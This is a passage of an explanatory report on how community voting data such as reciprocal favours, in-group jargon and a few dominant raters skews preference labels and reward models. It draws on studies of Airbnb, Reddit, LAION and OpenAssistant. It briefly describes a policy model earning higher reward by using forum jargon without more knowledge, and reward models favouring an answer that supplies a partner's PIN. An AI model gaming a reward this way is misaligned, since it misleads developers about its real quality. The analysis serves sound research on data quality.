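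Airbnb ran a randomised test of the same idea in 2014. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared hosts and guests whose reviews appeared immediately with others whose reviews stayed hidden until both had written one or the deadline had passed. Hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and the return of kind reviews, but it barely changed average ratings. They report that 74% of guests' ratings had five stars without hiding and 73% with it, while the share of guests' reviews with negative text was 13% without hiding and 14% with it. The clearest change was a 31% fall in one-star ratings from guests, which Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, attribute to less retaliation.

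The effect was much smaller than on RentACoder partly because average ratings and correlations measure different things. Two people can stop copying each other's ratings without changing the averages much. Hiding reviews also only prevents people from responding to a review they have read, so a guest who had a pleasant breakfast with the host can still give a generous rating.

Members of CouchSurfing, a site for travellers who stay in strangers' homes, rated how close a friend another member was and how much they trusted that member. The other member could see the friendship rating, but nobody else could see the trust rating. Teng, Lauterbach and Adamic, in *I rate you. You rate me. Should we do so publicly?*, found a correlation of 0.73 between two members' friendship ratings of each other and 0.39 between their trust ratings. They attributed the difference to people adjusting the rating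 that the other would see, since users they surveyed found neither question harder than the other. But friendship is also by nature more mutual than trust. A patient can trust a doctor with their life without the doctor trusting them in return, while two people who met once at a party will both know that they aren't best friends.

The same study has a better comparison, much closer to a forum vote. Epinions users could rate each other's reviews under their own names or anonymously. Averaged over pairs of users who rated each other's reviews, the correlation between the two users' ratings was 0.475 for named ratings and 0.135 for anonymous ones. Named ratings were also higher, at 4.71 stars out of 5 against 3.84. Harsh raters might prefer to be anonymous, so Teng and colleagues took 7,484 users who had rated both ways and compared one rating of each kind from every user. Named ratings still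 averaged 4.76 and anonymous ones 4.01. Users chose when to be anonymous, probably when they had something unkind to say, so the figures don't show how the same review would have been rated under each rule. They do suggest that many people are unwilling to give somebody's writing an honest bad rating under their own name.

Approval given in return for approval can still reflect a member's real opinion. On CouchSurfing, members could vouch publicly for people they considered trustworthy. When recipients were able to vouch back, they did so about 70% of the time. Those who did had privately rated the other person's trustworthiness at 4.47 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.19 for those who didn't. A developer who deleted every returned vouch would therefore lose some honest information.

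### From a returned favour to a reward score

Two equally good answers on the invented forum each draw 5 votes from members who have no stake in either author. One author has upvoted many other members' posts, and 3 of those members upvote this author's answer in return, so the label records an 8 to 5 preference for it.

That lead is enough to form a training pair under a rule that accepts any difference in votes, but not under the logarithmic or doubled-votes rules. With 6 returned favours, the count is 11 to 5, which is enough under all three rules. A strict vote threshold can therefore filter out the effect of a few returned favours, but not of many.

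The reward model receives only the text, not the authors' names, so the false label teaches it to favour well-connected authors only if they write differently from everyone else.

Suppose well-connected authors open 70% of their answers with a friendly greeting and other authors open 30% with one. Each pair has one answer from each group, the answers are equally good, and the well-connected author always wins because of returned favours. Only the winner has a greeting in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), and only the loser has one in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The remaining pairs provide no information about greetings. When just one answer has a greeting, that answer wins 84% of the time (49/58), and the best-fitting score for a greeting is the logarithm of 49/9, about 1.69. This is higher than the score of 1.39 for a reply that wins 80% of comparisons on merit.

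If the groups use greetings 55% and 45% of the time, the greeting wins 60% of the informative pairs and adds about 0.40 to the reward. If both groups use greetings equally often, the greeting wins half the pairs and adds nothing. The favours then only add noise, which makes the reward model less confident overall without biasing it toward either group's style.

Real text has thousands of features, and a model can combine many faint differences into a strong guess about who wrote something. Deleting author names from the dataset doesn't prevent this. In a forum with 12 regulars, a model might learn to recognise individual people by their writing habits.

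None of these studies tests whether authors who receive more returned favours write differently. The nearest evidence, which is weak, comes from Amazon's top reviewers. Teng and colleagues found that those who used their real names had more fans than those with pen names (37 against 29 on average) and wrote slightly longer reviews (377 words against 364). A reward model could learn little from a difference of 13 words. Livan and colleagues found that the people who gained most from traded ratings had few ratings to begin with. If that holds on a forum, the style that gets an undeserved bonus may be that of ambitious newcomers rather than long-standing members.

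To test the condition directly, a developer with access to the vote log could group authors by how many of their votes come from people they had upvoted earlier, then train a classifier to predict an author's group from the text of an answer alone. The test should use authors left out of the training data, since otherwise the classifier may only have memorised a few people's favourite topics. If it does no better than chance, there is probably little for a reward model to learn.

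A classifier can do better than chance without any bias in the scores, because well-connected authors might have a distinctive style that comes from writing better answers, and those answers might have earned them their connections. So the second step is to ask outsiders to compare answers from the two groups without names or scores. If the reward model scores the well-connected author's answer higher in 70% of pairs and the outsiders prefer it in 52%, favours are a likely cause of the gap, along with any tastes the members share and the outsiders don't. The test needs a fair number of pairs, since the outsiders' figure has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 30 pairs and about 3.5 with 200.

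### Rating something that can't return the favour

Members can't trade votes with an AI model, so they have no reason to seek its favor. Ratings of Amazon products, which can't return a vote either, suggest how much difference this makes. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between product ratings given under real names (4.21 stars) and under pen names (4.19). On Epinions, where users rated reviews written by other users, the difference was almost a full star.

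The people around the AI can still return favours. If a member built the forum's assistant, a thumbs-down on its answer is also a small insult to that member, who may see it and remember. If members post AI answers under their own names, reciprocity affects the votes as it would on any other post, and the vote log won't identify which posts were machine-written.

The effect of members' loyalty to Dana depends on what they are asked to judge. Loyalty gives them no reason to prefer one of her assistant's answers over another, but it could have a large effect when they compare her assistant with a rival's, or when they give single answers a thumbs up or down. A bad mood after a downvote could also affect ratings of single answers. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* reports that users voted more harshly after a bad rating, and they might be just as harsh to a chatbot. Their mood would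 matter less when choosing between two answers, because they would have to pick one even if they disliked both.

Visible voting can distort preference data even when members are only choosing between two answers. If everyone can see that a respected member picked the first answer, picking the second means disagreeing in public. One Quora user interviewed for *Who is Authoritative?* said that people often voted to associate themselves with well-known figures in the start-up industry. Members could likewise vote for an AI's answer to associate themselves with someone who had already picked it.

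### Hidden votes and discounted ratings

A forum can hide voters' identities from authors so that authors don't know whose votes to return, although members can still tell their friends how they voted. Hiding authors' names from voters would also deal with votes cast out of loyalty, but in a group of 120 most people will recognise a regular's writing after two sentences.

Hiding ratings can also make people less likely to give them. In a laboratory market with 192 students, Bolton and colleagues found that making ratings blind cut the share of buyers who gave one from about 80% to 68%, and of sellers from about 60% to 34%. But on Airbnb, hiding reviews led to more of them, because people were curious about what the other side had written and could only find out by writing a review themselves. Upvotes have no text to be curious about, so hiding them would probably reduce voting on a forum,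 which would be a serious problem for a community that already produces few usable pairs.

The extra private rating that eBay adopted avoids most of this drawback. In the laboratory version, adding it didn't significantly reduce the number of ratings, and the market became 27% more efficient. A forum could keep its public upvotes for thanks and encouragement, add a private button for "this was the better answer", and use only the private votes for training. CouchSurfing now has private references too, and may remove public ones that are clearly retaliatory, according to its help page *What Are References and How Do They Work*.

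A developer can discount votes already cast that look like returned favours. Livan and colleagues found that deleting a small share of the mutual votes between the least active members was enough to close the difference in reputation, so those votes may be a good place to start. They treated this as a thought experiment, because a site that openly deleted mutual ratings would discourage people from rating at all. This is less of a concern for a developer who only leaves the votes out of the training data, since members keep their upvotes and their standing on the forum.

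This is harder to do well in a small community. If half of all links have a match by chance, deleting every mutual vote would remove the 3 favours from the 8-to-5 example, but also two or three of the 5 honest votes on each side. Restricting the deletions to inactive members keeps more of the honest votes but misses any favours traded among the regulars, who in the invented forum are 12 people casting 70% of the votes.

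## In-group signalling and the reward for sounding like a member

Deleting traded votes wouldn't make the forum's labels neutral, because members may also favour replies that sound like the forum, whoever wrote them. A reward model can learn this preference more easily than it can learn about vote trading, because the preference depends on the text of the reply.

In-group signalling means using words, references or positions that mark the writer as a member, and winning approval for doing so. These markers are easy to see in a forum's posts, but the approval is hard to attribute to them because members could upvote the same posts for better reasons.

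### Jargon, expertise and marks of membership

Suppose the invented forum is about baking bread, and a newcomer asks why her loaf came out dense. Her dough was too dry. One member tells her to use 750 grams of water for every kilogram of flour. Another tells her to "go up to 75% hydration", which means the same thing, since bakers express water as a percentage of the flour's weight. A third calls the loaf "a classic Martin" and then repeats the first member's advice. (Martin once baked a loaf so dense that he still uses it as a doorstop.)

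If members prefer the second reply to the first, they may just like its brevity, although the newcomer will have to look up the term. They may also have noticed that people who talk about hydration tend to know a lot about bread. The joke about Martin contains no information about bread, so any extra votes it gets come from members who are rewarding the sign of membership or who find the joke funny.

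A developer would want to keep the votes that reward expertise and discard those that reward sounding like a member. Votes that reward jargon for its brevity are worth keeping only if the assistant's users know the jargon too. The vote counts don't distinguish between these motives.

A reward model can learn to favour jargon even when voters are rewarding expertise. Suppose replies with jargon beat replies without it 70% of the time, only because experienced bakers write them. The best-fitting score for jargon is then the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. Jargon is a reasonable sign of a good answer on the forum, but a policy model can learn to use it and earn a higher reward without learning more about bread.

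### Two experiments that would separate them

The first experiment varies only the author's apparent membership. Half the members see the plain reply under an eight-year-old profile, and the other half see it under a profile created yesterday. Any difference in votes beyond chance must come from the profile. Favouring the older profile could still be sensible, since experienced members are more often right, so the experiment should use replies that voters can easily check.

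The second experiment varies the wording of a single claim. Members compare the plain reply with the one about Martin, with the writers' names hidden. Outsiders do the same after reading a glossary and the story of the doorstop, so they understand the joke. If members pick the Martin version 60% of the time and outsiders pick it 50% of the time, the members are probably rewarding the sign of membership. The two versions should be about the same length, to separate the effect of jargon from that of brevity.

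A 60% win rate corresponds to a score of about 0.41. Detecting it reliably takes roughly 200 independent comparisons. 120 members could provide that many by making a few each, although several votes on the same pair aren't fully independent. The wording experiment matters more for training, because the reward model receives the wording but not the author's profile.

### What predicts approval on Reddit

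Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts made from May to September 2020 in the 100 subreddits that gave the most "gold", a paid award. They ruled out a randomised experiment because it would have meant manipulating what users wrote. A post counted as well received if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. They compared these posts with lower-scoring ones from the same subreddit and day, about 813,000 posts in all, and adjusted for the author's account age, posting rate and recent scores.

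The table gives some of the results for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature of the post | Change in the odds of a high score |
|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | +43% |
| Ease of reading | +40% |
| Words of agreement, such as "OK" | +2% |
| General informality | −2% |
| Toxicity | −5% |
| Conjunctions | −8% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | −29% |

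Hedging also lowered the odds slightly. The large reward for readable posts is some evidence against the idea that communities mainly reward insider language, which tends to be hard for others to read. But the features are general, such as counts of emotional words or pronouns, and none measures a community's own jargon, so a joke about Martin would go unnoticed.

This study comes closest to varying the author when it compares newcomers with established users. Accounts less than 90 days old had 6% lower odds of a high score, which would reduce a 25% chance to about 24%. Readable writing raised newcomers' odds by 65%, compared with 40% for established users. Informal language lowered the odds of receiving an award by 5% for newcomers and only 2% for established users, which fits the idea that people tolerate a casual tone more readily from insiders.

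The differences are small, however, and the age of a Reddit account is a poor measure of membership. Someone with a ten-year-old account may have joined a particular subreddit yesterday, and readers may not check. Newcomers' posts could also be worse in ways that the features don't capture. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the wording and the votes, which the team acknowledges it can't test.

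They also trained models to predict which posts would do well, and measured them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen well-received post above a randomly chosen poorly received one. Guessing gives 0.5. One model for all 100 subreddits reached 0.654, while separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.726. Separate models helped most in subreddits whose posts were furthest from the Reddit average, so communities seem to reward partly different things. In five subreddits where prediction worked especially well, the written rules covered civility and formatting but almost none of the other features that earned votes, so newcomers have to learn those by watching.

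### What outsiders miss

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise which comments a community likes. They used 75,000 comments written in 2016 and 2017 on 15 subreddits. Half scored in the top 5% for their subreddit and the rest below the 70th percentile.

GPT-4o, given the comment, a description of the subreddit and the comment it replied to, reached an AUC of 0.62. Much smaller models with the same context reached about 0.70 after training on the communities' own votes, and the best model, trained separately on each subreddit, reached 0.74. The ranking model that Gao and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes reached only 0.59, so learning what Reddit users like in general was not enough. Ranking comments from least to most toxic did slightly worse than guessing.

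A single version of the best model, trained on all 15 subreddits together, reached 0.73. The communities may still have different standards despite this small difference, because a model can often predict the subreddit from the topic and then apply that subreddit's standards.

With simple prompts, the general-purpose models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had liked. The team read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why. In gaming subreddits, it often rejected inside jokes and memes as irrelevant. It also tended to reject short or profane comments that members had enjoyed. Elsewhere, it approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too crude for an expert community such as r/AskHistorians.

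The judge's mistakes on gaming seem to come from in-group signalling, or at least shared humour, that an outsider doesn't appreciate. The mistakes on history seem to come from the members' expertise, because they knew something the judge didn't. A developer who sees only that the community and an outside judge disagree can't tell which is the cause. Discarding every pair they disagree on would remove some of the best labels along with the worst.

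GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the general-purpose models in the study, are now old. Newer models may recognise far more, though no model is likely to recognise a joke that only 120 people have heard.

Some features that predicted approval in one community predicted disapproval in another. *VASTU* used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to see which features counted for or against a comment. Polite, supportive language was the strongest sign of a liked comment in advice subreddits (+0.121), but it counted against comments in gaming (−0.056) and science (−0.048). Words such as "I" and "me" counted for comments in advice (+0.098) and against them in science (−0.070).

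First-person language in an advice forum is hard to classify because it can both signal membership and convey useful information. A writer who says "I went through this last year" sounds like a member of the group, but also gives evidence of knowing about the problem. A reward model trained on the forum's votes would probably favour first-person stories. An AI has had no such experience, so the same phrase from an assistant would still sound friendly but would not be evidence of knowledge.

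### Group loyalty on Birdwatch

People can signal membership through the positions they take as well as the words they use. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) studied Birdwatch, a Twitter pilot in which users wrote notes about potentially misleading tweets and rated each other's notes. Users' politics predicted their judgements far better than the content of the tweets or notes did. Users were more likely to write negative notes about political opponents' tweets and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

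Raters favoured notes from their own side even though they were supposed to be judging helpfulness, so asking people to judge quality doesn't stop this bias. But notes from the other side were about different tweets and made different arguments, so some may have deserved their low ratings. Twitter later adopted a bridging algorithm, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

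Researchers could detect group loyalty on Birdwatch because both sides took part. In a forum where nearly everyone is on the same side, a reply from the other side may lose by 14 votes to 2 and look like a bad reply.

### How members acquire the language

Members learn a community's language over time, so using it signals experience as well as belonging. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied this on two beer-review sites in a 2013 paper, *No Country for Old Members*. Newcomers first adopted the community's way of writing and then helped change it. About a third of the way through their time there, they stopped picking up new terms and kept the ones they had. A blog post about the paper, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, notes that this happened at the same stage whether a member stayed for one year or ten.

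Jargon makes a bread forum's votes harder to interpret. When only one of two replies uses it, the other often comes from a newcomer, who may also know less about bread. A vote for the experienced member's knowledge can then be mistaken for a vote for the jargon.

How much the reward model learns about a term also depends on how common the term is. If each reply independently has a 50% chance of using it, half of all pairs contain one reply with the term and one without. If the chance is 90%, only 18% of pairs differ this way (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A term that almost everyone uses therefore provides little training signal, however much members value it. Terms that only some members use provide much more, and they also best separate insiders from newcomers.

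The age of the votes matters too. A forum's archive may cover several generations of slang, and a phrase that marked a member as up to date in 2019 might now mark them as old-fashioned. If the twelve regulars settled into their habits years ago, they might even prefer the older terms. That is a guess, since the beer study measured how people wrote, not how they voted.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), an observational study, examined an Instagram community whose members misspelled hashtags about eating disorders. Posts with spellings further from the original received more likes, although the misspelling added nothing to the meaning. In-group signalling could explain this, but a hashtag also affects who finds a post. The people who searched for the stranger spellings may have been more committed members who liked more posts in general.

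### Insiders as better readers

Members' shared background can also improve their judgement. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked 321 people to judge from Reddit users' posts whether they were distressed and whether they were seeking support. The 1,198 posts came from six subreddits for particular groups, including veterans, fathers and non-binary people. In-group raters belonged to the group and knew which subreddit the posts came from, while out-group raters saw only the text.

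The researchers combined the in-group ratings of each post into a community judgement, excluding a rater's own answer when comparing that rater with the community. In-group raters matched the community judgement on distress 82.3% of the time, and out-group raters 80.5%. The odds of a match were 18% higher for the in-group (95% confidence interval 1% to 39%). On support-seeking, the rates were nearly the same, at 77.5% for the in-group and 77.1% for the out-group.

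The small gap may partly reflect the choice of posts, since the researchers searched for posts with signs of distress, which outsiders can easily recognise. In a random subset of 240 posts, the in-group's odds of a match were 32% higher. In that subset, outsiders thought veterans were seeking support in 86% of cases, compared with 63% for veterans themselves. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but it would fit a habit among veterans of describing problems without wanting help.

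The experiment changed two things at once, because in-group raters shared an identity with the author and also knew the source. Knowing the source may explain much of the result. In-group raters who were new to the subreddit and had browsed it for only five to ten minutes matched the community 82.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those who already used it, which was not a significant improvement. If that carries over to the bread forum, a short introduction might be enough to make outsiders useful judges.

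The "in-group" here was also much looser than a tight-knit community. Only 6% of the in-group raters were active users of the subreddit, and they had no reason to know the people who wrote the posts. Nobody asked those writers how they felt, so matching the community's judgement could mean reading a post more accurately or just making the same mistakes as other people from the group. Still, raters were judging how the writer felt, not whether the post was good, so they had little opportunity to reward someone for sounding like a member. More accurate reading is therefore a plausible explanation for at least part of the gain.

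Using a language model as the outside judge is cheaper than recruiting people, but Aquilina and colleagues found that it would introduce different errors. Human outsiders overestimated distress in 18% of posts and underestimated it in 19%. Olmo-3, an open-weight model, overestimated it in 42% and underestimated it in 4%, while Claude Opus 4 overestimated it in 10% and underestimated it in 34%. Telling the open-weight models about the community reduced their overestimates but made them miss more real distress.

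### Testing the reward model itself

The wording experiment also works on a reward model, which can score two versions of the same reply without human votes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models this way on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took a standard set of preference pairs, mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, and translated the prompts and responses into AAL using rules that AAL speakers had checked.

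All 17 models chose the preferred response less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured a reply that supplied a PIN when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than its AAL translation, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAL, so training a policy model with them would reward it for answering AAL speakers in another dialect.

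The result was less clear for pairs that people had written. On these, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two had no clear preference. Some of the original penalty may therefore have been for awkward machine translation. The human-written pairs also had problems, since they came mostly from social media and had no prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model.

Preference labels typically come from crowd workers, so this evidence is not about small communities. *Rejected Dialects* suggests that the models did worse on African American Language partly because their training data contained little of it. If so, a reward model can penalise a group's language even if no rater disliked it. Data from a forum of 120 bakers could cause the same problem, because it would contain very little of almost anyone else's language.

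To check for this, the forum's developer could ask members to write 200 replies twice, once in the forum's usual language and once in plain English, and compare the scores. Having people write both versions avoids the translation problem. Since only differences between scores matter, adding 0.41 to replies that mention Martin has the same effect as subtracting 0.41 from replies that don't. If the version in the forum's language regularly scores higher, briefed outsiders can judge the same pairs to see whether it deserves the higher score.

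## When a few people supply most of the ratings

Rater concentration, the degree to which a few people supply most of the ratings, can skew preference data even when every vote is honest and nobody trades favours or rewards insiders. In the invented forum, 12 people cast 70% of the votes. If those 12 enjoy jokes about Martin, members in general will appear from the data to enjoy them too.

### Measuring concentration

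The simplest measure is the top-k share, the fraction of all ratings that come from the k most active people. The forum's top-12 share is 70%. The effective number of raters uses everybody's share:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first rater's share of all ratings, s₂ the second's, and so on. If n people are equally active, each share is 1/n and the formula gives n. A group of m equally active people with a combined share S adds S²/m to the sum, so for the forum:

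0.7²/12 + 0.3²/108 = 0.0408 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.0417, and 1 / 0.0417 ≈ 24

The 120 members count as 24. The sum is also the chance, here 1 in 24, that two votes picked at random came from the same person, if the first is put back before the second is picked.

The effective number can change while the top-12 share stays the same. Suppose one regular casts 37% of the votes and the other eleven cast 3% each. The top-12 share is still 70%, but the effective number falls to about 7.

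The effective number also says how far the votes are likely to stray from what members think on average. If members' tastes vary independently, the forum's votes represent its membership about as well as 24 members picked at random would. The typical error is √5, or about 2.2, times what it would be if all 120 voted equally often. (Raters whose errors go in the same direction are worth even less than this, and the formula takes no account of that.)

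Neither measure shows how many people rated each item. A dataset can have hundreds of raters and still have only one rating for most of its items.

### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, trained it on individual ratings instead of preference pairs, but developers use its scores much as they use a reward model's. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made the predictor and tested which images it scores highly.

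Schuhmann combined three datasets.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Who rated them | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The Simulacra ratings came through a bot on Discord, a chat platform. Volunteers from AI-art communities used it to generate images and then rate them. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, or roughly 3,000 each. If those 50 were equally active, and so were the other 244, the sum would be:

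0.874²/50 + 0.126²/244 = 0.0153 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0153, and 1 / 0.0153 ≈ 65

Any inequality within either group increases the sum, so the effective number is at most 65. For LAION-Logos, it is at most 18.

Schuhmann's way of combining the data gave these few people even more influence. The training set included each image once, with its average score, so a Simulacra image with a single rating counted as much as a contest photograph with 200. The 50 enthusiasts supplied only about 0.3% of all the ratings in the three datasets, but if they rated a similar mix of images to everyone else, they determined the labels of about 30% of the training images.

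Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. Most of the 177 showed realistic landscapes or people, and they included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Islamic or ancient Egyptian work reached 6.5, partly because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects, which make up much of those collections.

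In a collection of mostly modern Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Web images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to pass the cut-off, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

These preferences spread widely. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on images that the predictor had selected. Researchers also use the predictor's scores to grade AI-generated pictures, and at least one company has used it to choose images for an internal dataset. LAION hadn't released a replacement by January 2026. Developers have become secretive about their training data, so it is hard to say how much the predictor has influenced newer image generators.

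The audit can't establish that the 50 enthusiasts are responsible for the predictor's taste. About 60% of the training images came from the photography site, with some 200 ratings each. A liking for realistic city scenes also seems more typical of contest photographers than of the Simulacra volunteers, whose tastes lean towards fantasy and the esoteric, according to the Simulacra documentation. Schuhmann also chose the model's design by judging which results he liked best, a choice the audit emphasizes. Finding out what the 50 contributed would require retraining the predictor without their ratings and comparing the scores.

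### OpenAssistant and what came after it

Schuhmann also worked on OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected open training data for chatbots. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues released 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). More than 13,500 volunteers took part, over a hundred times the membership of the invented forum.

The number of contributors is a poor guide to the number of opinions in the data. The team reports that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and warns that their values and interests are probably over-represented. If 100 of the 13,500 contributors had done half the work, for example, the effective number of contributors would have been about 400. The project also awarded points for completed tasks and ranked people on daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards.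 This is a good way to get more data from volunteers, but it probably made contributions more uneven.

A survey announced on the project's Discord channel drew 270 responses. The respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26, and their education and familiarity with AI varied widely. Active Discord users were more likely to see and answer the survey, so the figures may describe the power users better than the other volunteers.

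OpenAssistant limited how much one person could affect any single label. Several volunteers independently ranked the replies to each prompt, and the team merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. A beats C by 3 to 0, B beats C by 3 to 0, and A beats B by 2 to 1. The method accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted, which here gives A, B, C. A power user could contribute only one ranking to each merged result, but could contribute to thousands of results.

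The volunteers also received written instructions to put accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore their personal beliefs. Clear instructions might make it less harmful for a few people to supply most of the ratings, because people who apply the same standard should disagree less. Kilcher and colleagues leave this question open.

Developers now rely less on volunteers. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used 150,000 manually labelled examples, in each of which annotators ranked three candidate answers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and AI models curated the preference data together. In one of its tests, annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while annotators who also had guidelines and notes on the task improved it by 1.1 points.

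Other projects let an existing reward model assign the labels. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) used a reward model called ArmoRM to label its preference pairs, and repeated the experiment with OpenAssistant's 2023 reward model as a check. Human majorities agreed with the reward model's choice in 71.4% of the cases they judged. Using one model to label everything concentrates the ratings as much as possible, with an effective number of one. Many people's judgements may have gone into training that model, but any mistake it learned, such as a bias toward long answers, will recur throughout the new dataset.

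### Learning the rater instead of the task

A model in training learns anything that helps it predict the labels. If one person with a distinctive habit supplied a quarter of the labels, learning that habit can improve the model's predictions just as learning the task does.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed this with three datasets of language questions written by crowd workers. The smallest, OpenBookQA, had 5,457 questions from 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. The researchers trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, to answer the questions. When they included the writer's identity with each question, accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two datasets were under two points, and one of them could have been due to chance.

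BERT could often identify which worker had written an example. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a worker's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. BERT's F1 score was 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most productive worker and 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five on CommonsenseQA. It stayed below 0.5 on MNLI, a much larger dataset whose 380 workers contributed more evenly.

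The researchers then tested the model on questions written by workers whose examples were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of workers they tried was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other datasets were mixed, and accuracy sometimes rose.

Geva and colleagues tested whether those workers had just written harder questions. They held out the examples of one productive worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set. If the questions were simply hard, a few extra examples shouldn't have helped much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done poorly because it hadn't learned the worker's habits. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

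These workers wrote the examples, whereas a forum's voters judge text that others wrote, and the reward model receives no information about who voted, so the experiments apply most directly to what regulars write. But *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators also quickly become distinguishable once their labels and written explanations are grouped together. An upvote comes without an explanation, so it reveals much less about the voter.

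However, a reward model can reflect the regulars' tastes without identifying them. Suppose the forum adds an AI assistant and members choose between pairs of its answers. Each regular makes 420 choices and picks the shorter answer 80% of the time. Each of the other 108 members makes 20 choices and picks the shorter answer 40% of the time. The regulars again supply 70% of the data, so the shorter answer wins 68% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4). The best-fitting score advantage for the shorter answer is the natural logarithm of 68/32, about 0.75.

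If every member counted equally, the shorter answer would win only 44% of the time and its score would be −0.24. The reward model learns to favour shorter answers even though most members prefer longer ones.

A random test set won't reveal this, because the regulars supply 70% of its votes too. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing. The forum's developer could keep all the votes of 30 ordinary members out of training and check how well the reward model predicts them. If it predicts the regulars' new votes much better, it has probably learned what the 12 regulars like.

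### How few votes can change a result

A few votes can matter even in a huge dataset. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner on several AI leaderboards. These leaderboards give each AI system one score, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems' scores, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

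| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change the winner | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In two votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), one version of GPT-4 lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

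This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two versions were almost tied and a small change in their scores was enough to reverse their order. Professional basketball results were just as fragile by this measure, with 17 of 109,892 games enough to change the top team, even though basketball scores don't depend on a few people's tastes. The researchers also deliberately picked the most damaging votes, whereas a regular's votes are scattered across easy and close comparisons. Still, one regular on the invented forum casts nearly 6% of the votes, more than twice the share that changed the winner on MT-bench, the least fragile leaderboard.

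Huang and colleagues think MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. If so, that would support using fewer, better raters. But MT-bench compared only six systems, and wider gaps between them could have the same effect.

Reward models seem to withstand random errors better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models on a public set of chatbot comparisons after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of the pairs. To halve the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, Wu had to swap about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

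The harm depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the models kept most of what they had learned. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly wiped it out. A few regulars are most likely to decide a forum's label on these close pairs, because a lead of one or two votes is easy to overturn. The regulars wouldn't reverse every close pair, as Wu did, so the harm should be smaller, but it could still be greater than their share of the votes suggests.

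The usual check might not reveal the problem. When 10% of labels were swapped at random, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were swapped, using a reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than choosing at random, although the scores of the chosen responses kept rising.

### Giving some members bigger votes

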